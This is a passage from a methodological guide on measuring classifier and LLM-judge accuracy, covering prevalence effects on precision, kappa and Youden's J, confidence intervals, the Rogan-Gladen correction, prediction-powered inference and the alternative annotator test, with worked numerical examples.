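For rare concepts, precision depends mostly on specificity. If one post in a thousand breaks a platform's rules and a model wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand, about half of the flagged posts are harmless, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. In the planet example, 90 per cent precision at 1 per cent prevalence would require about 99.9 per cent specificity.

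These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the classifier moves to a new collection. They may not, since specificity depends on how closely the non-members resemble members. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B judged whether other models had answered exam questions correctly. Its J was 0.67 for one model's mathematics answers and 0.18 for another's biology answers. A user can estimate the precision on a particular catalogue by checking a random sample of its positive verdicts.

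### When agreement is high and kappa is low

Two people can also agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding by examining their left eyes. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 per cent, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes". When the researchers changed the data to 27 agreements on "yes" and 26 on "no", with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

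One proposed remedy is the *prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK), which is 2*p*ₒ − 1. For the dogs' left eyes it is 0.77. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also reports PABAK, because its expert annotators agreed 92.6 per cent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.067. But PABAK is just accuracy rescaled, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. If 1 per cent of the entities are members, a classifier that rejects everything has a PABAK of 0.98.

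The low kappa for the dogs was useful because it showed that the examiners rarely agreed on "no". At least one examiner answered "no" for eight dogs, but they agreed on only one of those. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting positive and negative agreement separately, which here gives 94 per cent for "yes" and 22 per cent for "no". The formulas are the same as those for the two F1 scores.

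Low prevalence can shrink kappa towards zero, but it can't make it negative. Kappa and J always have the same sign, because both are positive exactly when TP × TN is greater than FP × FN. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared a model's judgements of coding agents with people's on four measures and reported kappas of 0.85, 0.37, −0.01 and −0.02. The paper attributes the negative values largely to how rare violations were on those two measures. Rarity explains why the values are so close to zero, but not why they are negative. A negative kappa means that the model and the people flagged the same cases no more often than expected by chance. With so few violations, they probably had no flagged cases in common. This result doesn't show that the model can find such violations, and it is only weak evidence that it can't.

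### How much a small set can establish

Allen's 49 out of 50 is an estimate of GPT-4's sensitivity on planets of this kind. A *confidence interval* gives a range of values compatible with the result. The familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.94 to 1.02, which is impossible at the upper end. If GPT-4 had been right about all 50, the formula would have given an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations with 100 items that such 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

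[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 49 out of 50, this gives an interval of 0.895 to 0.996. The interval for specificity is the same, since GPT-4 also got 49 of the 50 non-planets right.

When a concept is rare, precision depends heavily on where specificity falls in that range. At 1 per cent prevalence and a sensitivity of 0.98, precision is 9 per cent if specificity is 0.895 and 71 per cent if it is 0.996. Allen's hundred verdicts are therefore very weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would pick planets out of a large catalogue.

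To choose the size of a set, the user decides how narrow the interval must be and guesses the likely score, perhaps from a small pilot. The table gives 95 per cent Wilson intervals for two observed scores.

| Entities of that kind | Observed score 90% | Observed score 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79–96% | 90–100% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 93–99% |
| 200 | 85–93% | 95–99% |
| 500 | 87–92% | 96–99% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 97–99% |

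The left-hand column counts members when the user is estimating sensitivity and non-members when estimating specificity. A random sample of 1,000 entities with 1 per cent prevalence has about ten members, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The two groups can differ in size. To show that a classifier wrongly accepts fewer than one non-member in a thousand, the user needs about 3,000 non-members with no errors (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), whereas a hundred members may be enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with about ten labelled items of each kind and use the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two groups, although their aim is to correct a count.

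### Sampling by verdict when members are rare

Labelling a random sample is wasteful when almost everything in it is a non-member. One alternative is to run the classifier first, then label some of the entities it accepted and some it rejected. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) did this with passages from online platforms' terms and conditions, where fewer than 4 per cent of the possible labels were positive. Its annotator read 60 passages that the classifier had assigned to a category and 15 that it had not. The paper warns that its scores describe only this sample and that 15 passages are too few to conclude much about recall.

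To estimate scores for the whole collection, the user has to weight each group by its size. Suppose a classifier accepts 300 of 10,000 entities and rejects 9,700. Experts label 150 of the accepted entities and find 50 members, which implies about 100 among all 300. They also label 300 of the rejected entities and find one member, which implies about 32 among all 9,700. Sensitivity is then about 100/132, or 76 per cent. Without the weights, the estimate would be 50/51, or 98 per cent.

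The weighted estimate can also change greatly with one or two labels. It would have been 100 per cent if the 300 rejected entities had included no members, and 61 per cent if they had included two. If the classifier gives graded scores, the user can label more of the entities that it only narrowly rejected. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) grouped paragraphs by the model's predicted probability, drew 60 from each of ten groups, and compared this with a random sample of 600. Across a thousand repetitions, the reported spread of the recall estimates was 0.014 with the groups and 0.034 with random sampling.

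### Entities from the same class

The Wilson interval assumes that errors are independent, but errors on entities from one class often aren't. The entities share a definition, so a model that misreads one clause may get many of them wrong. Their descriptions also tend to be alike. Similarly, a dog's left and right eyes tend to resemble each other, and Kowalska and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes intervals too narrow.

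The formula for correlated votes also applies to verdicts with correlated errors. Allen and Groth had roughly 800 verdicts on Wikidata, in 20 classes of up to 40 entities. If errors within a class had a correlation of 0.1, the 800 verdicts would be equivalent to about 800/(1 + 39 × 0.1), or 163, independent ones. The margin of error on their best model's accuracy of 83 per cent would grow from about 2.6 percentage points to 5.8.

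A common correction, the clustered standard error, adds a term for every pair of entities from the same class. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were still too narrow in small sets, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters was reliable. Someone claiming that a method works for concepts in general should therefore add more classes before adding more entities to each class. Even when the claim is about one concept, entities can form clusters, such as sister ships or the planets of one star.

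### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the user will do with the verdicts.

| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Comparing how common a concept is in several collections | J, or sensitivity and specificity |
| Screening a collection for rare members | Sensitivity, and precision at the collection's own prevalence |
| Reporting agreement between two fallible sources | Kappa, with positive and negative agreement |
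| Choosing a classifier when the costs of errors are known | Expected cost |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J as the way to choose a model judge. They assume that the judge's verdicts will be used to compare how often several systems do something, such as break a safety rule. If the true share is *x*, the share that the judge reports is

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

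If two systems truly differ by Δ*x*, the measured difference is J × Δ*x*. With a J of 0.6, a true difference of ten points becomes six. J doesn't depend on the prevalence in the reference set or on which class the user counts as positive. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order as J.

Their example has two judges and 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations.

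| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives / false negatives | 63 / 20 | 47 / 36 |
| False positives / true negatives | 133 / 784 | 69 / 848 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

B has higher accuracy and macro-F1, but Collot and colleagues conclude that A is better because it has a higher J. A's advantage is smaller than the difference in J suggests, because its extra false positives add noise to its counts. The ability to detect a small difference depends on J/√(*y*(1 − *y*)), which is 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B at this prevalence, so B would need only about 2 per cent more items than A to detect the same difference. If violations made up 1 per cent of the items, A would need about 11 per cent more than B.

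Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations that included sampling noise. Balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.7 for macro-F1, 67.5 for accuracy and 61.7 for F1. This supports using J in general, although the simulation drew error rates at random, so half of its judges were worse than chance. The argument also assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every system. That assumption failed in Fiedler's results, where Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on one model's biology answers and 0.18 on the other's.

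The case against J concerns the cost of errors. Written in terms of errors,

J = 1 − FN/members − FP/non-members

so with 100 members and 9,900 non-members, one missed member lowers J as much as 99 false positives. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that J treats the two errors as equally costly only when half the population are members. Lung cancer is more common in men, and Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would weigh a missed case differently for men and women. Yet choosing a cut-off separately for each group by J would do exactly that.

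J's weights are sometimes reasonable. When members are rare and a positive result leads only to a cheap second look, a missed member may well be worth many false alarms. Smits therefore objects to using J by default and recommends stating the costs. The expected cost per entity, with *P* for prevalence, is

cost of a miss × *P* × (1 − sensitivity) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − *P*) × (1 − specificity)

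In the example with two judges, A misses 16 fewer violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is the better choice if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. A has the higher J regardless of how bad each error is, because at this prevalence one miss lowers J as much as about eleven false alarms do.

Kappa is more useful when neither the verdicts nor the labels can be assumed correct. It treats the two alike, so it measures how well two imperfect sources agree. Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing judges because they assume the labels are correct, but some of Wikidata's labels are wrong. Anyone comparing kappas from different datasets should check that the concept is about equally common in each.

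### One score for many concepts

A classifier's average accuracy across concepts can hide a failure on one of them. If it classifies 97.5 per cent of the entities correctly for nineteen concepts and 50 per cent for a twentieth, its average is about 95 per cent, although on the twentieth it does no better than guessing. The average also hides opposite errors, since a model may accept too many entities under one definition and too few under another.

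Averages from real evaluations hide gaps of this size. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three model judges had an average kappa of 0.66 with human reviewers, but the values on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports that a classifier of AI security incidents had a precision of 93 per cent in its best categories and 13 per cent in its worst.

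Weighting the average F1 by category size hides failures on small categories even more. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. The category "Other" had an F1 of 0.404. It makes up 6.5 per cent of the full collection, so a fall in its F1 from 0.9 to 0.4 would lower the weighted average by only about 0.03. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.46, so the model was usually right when it used that label but missed more than half of the cases.

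A user who tests many concepts should publish the four counts for each one. A reader can then calculate any of the measures and see which kind of error is more common. A summary can give the range of sensitivity and specificity across concepts, and how many concepts fell below a minimum the user set in advance.

Scores for single concepts are noisy. With 20 members, a sensitivity of 90 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 70 to 97 per cent. If a classifier's true accuracy were 90 per cent on each of 20 concepts, and each concept were tested on 40 entities, the lowest score would typically be about 80 per cent by chance alone. The user should therefore retest low-scoring concepts on new entities before concluding that the classifier fails on them. Tai and Li flag the lowest-scoring category only if its F1 is reliably below that of the next lowest, and they test any revised definition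 on documents not used in the diagnosis.

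## Estimating how many items belong when the classifier errs

Sometimes the user only needs to know how many items fall under a concept, not which ones. For example, they may want to know what share of a million texts contain a threat. Using the share of positive verdicts as the estimate can give a figure that is far off, even when most of the verdicts are right.

### Correcting the share of positive verdicts

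The formula used above to compare judges links the true share of members, *x*, to the share of positive verdicts, *y*. Collecting its terms in *x* gives

*y* = J × *x* + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*y* + specificity − 1) / J

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the same formula under the name "adjusted count".

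Suppose a classifier gives positive verdicts to 8 per cent of a million texts, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share is

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.035

so about 35,000 texts are members, not 80,000. The classifier found about 32,000 of them and wrongly accepted about 48,000 others.

The raw share is right only when there are as many false positives as missed members. With these error rates, that means a third of the texts are members. The raw share is too high when fewer texts are members and too low when more are, so rare concepts tend to look more common than they are. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports this pattern in 2,977 British police logs, where correcting for the model's errors lowered the estimated share for all four kinds of vulnerability.

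The formula can give impossible answers. With a specificity of 0.95, about 5 per cent of verdicts would be positive even if no items belonged, so if only 3 per cent were positive, the corrected share would be below zero. This means that the estimated error rates are wrong for this collection, or that one of the figures is too far off by chance.

If a classifier's sensitivity is known, a batch in which it accepts nothing still limits how large the true share is likely to be. With a sensitivity of 0.2, no positive verdicts among 1,000 items would make a true share above 1.5 per cent unlikely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which a model judge with a sensitivity of roughly 0.2 flagged no cases, and concludes that a rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. That conclusion is too strong when the sensitivity is known.

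### How certain the corrected share is

The error rates come from a *calibration set*, the items that both people and the model have labelled. A small calibration set can make the corrected share almost useless. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study of the test, 31 of 32 people without the virus had tested negative. The corrected share is 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of this uncertainty arises because the earlier study included so few people without the virus. If all 32 had tested negative, the corrected share would have been 5.7 per cent, and if only 30 had, it would have been below zero.

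Rogan and Gladen proposed an interval of their own, but it performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a later one that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel derived for disease surveys. It starts from the approximate variance of the corrected share:

[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *x*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / J²

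Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of items with only a verdict, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled non-members and members. The first term comes from uncertainty about the share of positive verdicts, and the other two come from uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the square root of the whole expression. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, the method first adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labelled items, and about two of each to the verdicts. It then shifts the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1.

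Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled items. Their intervals contained the true share about 95 per cent of the time, whatever that share was. Intervals around the raw share almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

With a million texts, the first term is negligible, so *y* is effectively known exactly. In the example, uncertainty about specificity alone gives a margin of about 5 points with 100 labelled non-members and about 1.5 points with 1,000. With the small-sample adjustments and 100 labelled members, the interval runs from 0 to 7.5 per cent with 100 labelled non-members and from 1.9 to 5.0 per cent with 1,000. A margin of one point would take about 2,350 labelled non-members.

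Estimating sensitivity from 100 labelled members contributes a margin of error of only about 0.2 points, because an error in that estimate affects only the 3.5 per cent of texts that are members, whereas an error in the specificity estimate affects the other 96.5 per cent.

To divide a fixed number of labels between the two groups, Lee and colleagues recommend

*m*₀ ≈ (1/*y* − 1) × √κ × *m*₁, where κ = (1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)

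In the example, the rule gives about eight non-members for every member, or 890 and 110 out of 1,000 labels. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity are close to 1. Minimising the variance directly gives a ratio of about twenty to one, but this only reduces the margin from 1.64 points to 1.61. An equal split would give a margin of 2.17 points.

### When labels alone do better

If people can label 1,000 texts drawn at random from the collection, the user could ignore the model and estimate the share of members by counting them in the sample. In the example, that estimate has a margin of 1.1 points, which is smaller than the Rogan-Gladen correction achieves with 1,000 labels, however the user divides them. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the model's error rates. If the labelled texts are a random sample, it ignores how many of them are members, which is the most direct evidence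 available.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction has the smaller variance, assuming a very large number of verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity. If both are 0.9, the correction has the smaller variance when between 17 and 83 per cent of the items are members. At 0.95 the range widens to 6 to 94 per cent, and below about 0.85 there is no such range. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of AI answers, and none was accurate enough for this. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

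### Prediction-powered inference

A better way to use a random labelled sample is to combine its labels with the model's verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method, known as PPI, that makes no assumptions about how the model errs. For a share, the estimate is

PPI = *V*ᵤ + (*L* − *V*ₗ)

*V*ᵤ is the share of unlabelled items with positive verdicts, *V*ₗ is the same share for the labelled items, and *L* is the share of labelled items that people judged to be members. The term in brackets measures how far the verdicts overstate or understate the share of members, and the formula applies this correction to the whole collection.

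PPI can do worse than the labels alone if the model is inaccurate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ:

PPI++ = *L* + λ × (*V*ᵤ − *V*ₗ)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The best weight for a share, when the unlabelled items far outnumber the labelled ones, is approximately

λ = *x*(1 − *x*) × J / [*y*(1 − *y*)]

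λ equals the share of members among items judged positive minus the share among items judged negative. In the example, those shares are 39.7 and 0.4 per cent, so λ is about 0.39.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the million texts and find that 4.0 per cent are members, while the model accepts 8.6 per cent of the same texts and 8.0 per cent of the whole collection. This suggests that the sample contains slightly too many texts that look like members. PPI++ therefore lowers the estimate from 4.0 to 4.0 + 0.39 × (8.0 − 8.6), or about 3.8 per cent. Ordinary PPI makes the full adjustment and gives 3.4 per cent.

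The table shows the approximate 95 per cent margin, in percentage points, for 1,000 random labels and a very large number of verdicts. The first column uses the running example. In the other columns, sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Method | 3.5% members, J = 0.85 | 30% members, J = 0.9 | 30% members, J = 0.6 | 30% members, J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
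| Rogan-Gladen | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 15.2 |
| PPI | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

In the running example, PPI++ with 1,000 labels gives an estimate about as precise as 1,500 labels would give alone. The gain is modest because most of the positive verdicts are wrong. Ordinary PPI does worse than using the labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this happens when the verdicts vary too much relative to how closely they track the labels.

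The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so it magnifies every error in its inputs as J falls. PPI++ avoids this because λ shrinks along with J, and the estimate relies more on the labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with a large random calibration sample, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

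They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of AI models, labelling a random tenth of the votes and using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90 per cent intervals for a model's share of wins were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The widest of these covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent.

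### When the labels come from somewhere else

PPI and PPI++ assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the collection. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't, because sensitivity is measured only on members and specificity only on non-members. Suppose the calibration set in the example were half members. Its labels would average 50 per cent and its verdicts would average 47.5 per cent, so PPI would estimate 8.0 + 50 − 47.5, or 10.5 per cent. Rogan-Gladen would still give 3.5 per cent.

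Lee and colleagues claim on this basis that their method remains valid when the calibration set and the collection differ. In their simulation, they kept the true share in the collection at 50 per cent and varied the share in the calibration set from 25 to 75 per cent. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI did not.

The claim holds if the collection differs from the calibration set only in its proportions of members and non-members. The model must be as likely to recognise a member in the collection as in the calibration set, and as likely to reject a non-member. The claim fails if the collection contains different kinds of members or non-members from those in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and mention that the length or style of a text could violate it.

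A reference set designed to test a definition will often make the correction inaccurate too, because it deliberately includes many near misses. Suppose the model's specificity is 0.95 on the million texts but only 0.85 on the near misses. A correction based on the near misses would give a share of −9 per cent. If the set instead contained only obvious non-members, with a specificity of 0.99, the corrected share would be 7.9 per cent, more than double the true share. The labelled non-members used for a correction should resemble those in the collection.

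Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the exact size of the bias for a large calibration set:

bias = [*x* × (Se − Se₀) + (1 − *x*) × (Sp₀ − Sp)] / J₀

Se and Sp are the model's true sensitivity and specificity on the collection, and Se₀, Sp₀ and J₀ are the values from the calibration set. More labels of the same kind narrow the interval around the biased estimate but don't reduce the bias.

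A judge's error rates can differ greatly between short and long records. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges' sensitivity was between 84 and 88 per cent on the shortest third of the agents' records and between 18 and 48 per cent on the longest.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long texts, but this needs many labels. When Ameur and colleagues simulated a collection with 48 groups, 600 calibration labels gave usable error rates for groups covering only 21 per cent of the items, and 4,800 labels raised this to only 80 per cent. Correcting by group gave an average error of 19 points with 600 calibration labels and 8 points with 4,800. Labelling a random 12 per cent of the target items and using those labels to adjust the model's predictions,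 much as PPI does, gave an average error of about 2 points.

The random sample can favour some items, such as those with the least certain model verdicts. Each item must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the estimate must weight each labelled item by one divided by that chance.

### Comparing two sources with one calibration set

Reusing a calibration set is most tempting when the user wants to compare sources, for example by measuring how often each of two websites breaks a rule, because one set of labels would serve for both. If the classifier's error rates are the same on both sources, the measured difference is J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) times the true difference, so dividing it by J corrects it.

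If the model errs at different rates on the two sources, part of the difference in positive verdicts comes from those errors. Dividing the difference by J magnifies that part too. PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that adapting it to share calibration labels across sources turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Fiedler simulated two sources with a true difference of 5 points. In one series, J stayed at 0.3 for the first source and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. At 0.6, the correction with shared calibration was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each source stayed comparatively accurate.

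Fiedler's judges marked exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The "members" are correct answers, and each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed. The shared calibration set contained only Qwen's answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. PPI++ used as many labels in total as the shared correction, divided between the two models, and the separate Rogan-Gladen correction used twice as many.

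| Subject and judge | J for Gemma / Qwen | True difference | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
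| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind Qwen. The 95 per cent intervals lay entirely below zero, so a reader would have been confident of the wrong conclusion. Mistral Large accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. The shared correction used a rejection rate near zero for both models' correct answers, so it counted most of Gemma's rejected correct answers as wrong. With separate calibration, the interval included zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points because J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers.

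PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated the lead. Fiedler presents this as a sign that no method is safe when J is so low. The overstatement may also be partly bad luck, since all the estimates rest on a single random split of the questions into calibration and test sets.

The mathematics results show that sharing calibration between two models can mislead even when J doesn't clearly differ between them. The judges' J was moderate, and the difference in J between the models was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. A clear difference in J is still a good reason not to share calibration.

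Raw verdicts can also give the right difference in accuracy between two models by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated the accuracy of both models by 39 points, so the errors cancelled almost exactly.

Researchers can't always test whether error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs. The calibration set had no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the paper had to assume, as it acknowledges, that the error rates were the same for those pairs. To account for other uncertainty in its intervals, it resampled whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related, and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity each time.

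### Estimates without labels

Without labels, the verdicts can't determine the true share. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that limits on the error rates still give bounds. If 8 per cent of the verdicts are positive, a user who is confident that sensitivity is at least 0.80 and specificity at least 0.93 can conclude that the true share is between 1.1 and 10 per cent. Combining several models' verdicts can narrow this range only with assumptions about how the models' errors are related, and models often make the same mistakes.

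### What to report with a corrected share

If J is low or differs between sources, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result. To let readers judge this for themselves, the user should report:

- the raw share, the corrected share and the method of correction;
- sensitivity, specificity and J, with their intervals and the numbers of labelled members and non-members;
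- where the labelled items came from, and whether they were a random sample of the collection;
- the interval for the corrected share, and whether it allows for uncertainty in the calibration set as well as in the verdicts;
- for a comparison, whether each source had its own labels, and the difference in J with its interval;
- the share of members among the labelled items, if those items were a random sample, because this estimate does not depend on the model.

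## When people disagree about membership

The scores and corrections described so far assume that every item has one true label. For many everyday concepts, this assumption fails for borderline items because people disagree about whether they belong.

### Concepts without a sharp edge

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty students whether 540 things belonged to named categories, and asked them again in a later session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers about such items between sessions.

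*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that 17 per cent of the answers in the same data differed from the majority's. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) reanalysed 482 of the items. For 324 of them (about two-thirds), between 5 and 95 per cent of the students said yes. That share depends on which items the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how common borderline cases are in general. Hampton also notes that the items that divided the group tended to be those on which individual students contradicted themselves.

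One explanation is that people apply a word when something passes a threshold, and that the threshold varies. An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry concerns whether a man is tall. If thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that someone calls a man of height *x* tall is

*p*(yes) = Φ((*x* − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, people would call a man of 170 cm tall 2 per cent of the time, a man of 183 cm 73 per cent of the time and a man of 190 cm 98 per cent of the time. Neither answer about the man of 183 cm is a mistake.

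*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) applies the same idea to nouns, replacing height with similarity to a typical member. This idea fits the students' answers fairly well. In the 1998 analysis, typicality ratings predicted 86 per cent of the variation in how often students accepted each item.

People can also differ in what they look for. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) found groups of people who counted different items as likely members and gave weight to different attributes. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. People also overestimate how many others share their variant, according to Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*. Someone who labels a reference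 set alone may therefore not notice which labels others would dispute.

The students in 1978 saw only the names of categories. Giving people a definition removes some of the disagreement. For example, people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet can check whether it has cleared its orbit. But definitions also contain vague words. If a sailing boat is defined as a boat "propelled mainly by sail", and a boat uses its sails and its engine about equally, a single label records little more than one labeller's inclination.

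### Why a majority label misleads

The usual remedy is to ask several people and keep the majority's answer. This gives each item one label, but makes the model look worse than the people who supplied the labels.

Suppose three people judge borderline boats, and each independently answers "positive" 70 per cent of the time. Each person will match the majority of the three 79 per cent of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. A fourth person or a model that answered the same way would match that majority only 61 per cent of the time.

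Even without this advantage, 61 per cent means little until we know how well a person would do. The fair comparison is to measure how often one person agrees with the others, then how often the model agrees with those same people.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items. The test then has six steps:

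1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the omitted person.
3. Let ρₘ be the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the omitted person, and ρₕ the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρₘ is greater than ρₕ − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
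5. Repeat this for every person, and adjust for the number of tests.
6. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert labellers, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

With three people and yes/no labels, the model and the omitted person tie on most items. The omitted person does better only when all three people agree and the model gives the other label, while the model does better only when it matches the other two people and the omitted person doesn't.

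Suppose three trained labellers, Ida, Jon and Kay, judge 100 boats. They all agree on 70, and the model contradicts them on 11 of those. On each of the other 30, two labellers outvote the third. Ida is outvoted on 10 boats, Jon on 4 and Kay on 16. The model sides with the majority on 7 of the 10 boats where Ida is outvoted, 1 of the 4 where Jon is, and 11 of the 16 where Kay is.

| Left out | Model closer | Person closer | Ties | ρₘ | ρₕ | *p*-value with ε = 0.15 |
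|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 7 | 11 | 82 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.006 |
| Jon | 1 | 11 | 88 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Kay | 11 | 11 | 78 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

The *p*-values come from a paired *t*-test. Each item scores +1 if the person was closer, −1 if the model was closer and 0 for a tie. If *d* is the average of these scores and *s* their standard deviation, then

*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*)

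For Ida, this is (0.04 − 0.15)/0.042, or −2.6. After the adjustment for three tests, the model wins against Ida and Kay but not against Jon, and two wins out of three are enough to pass.

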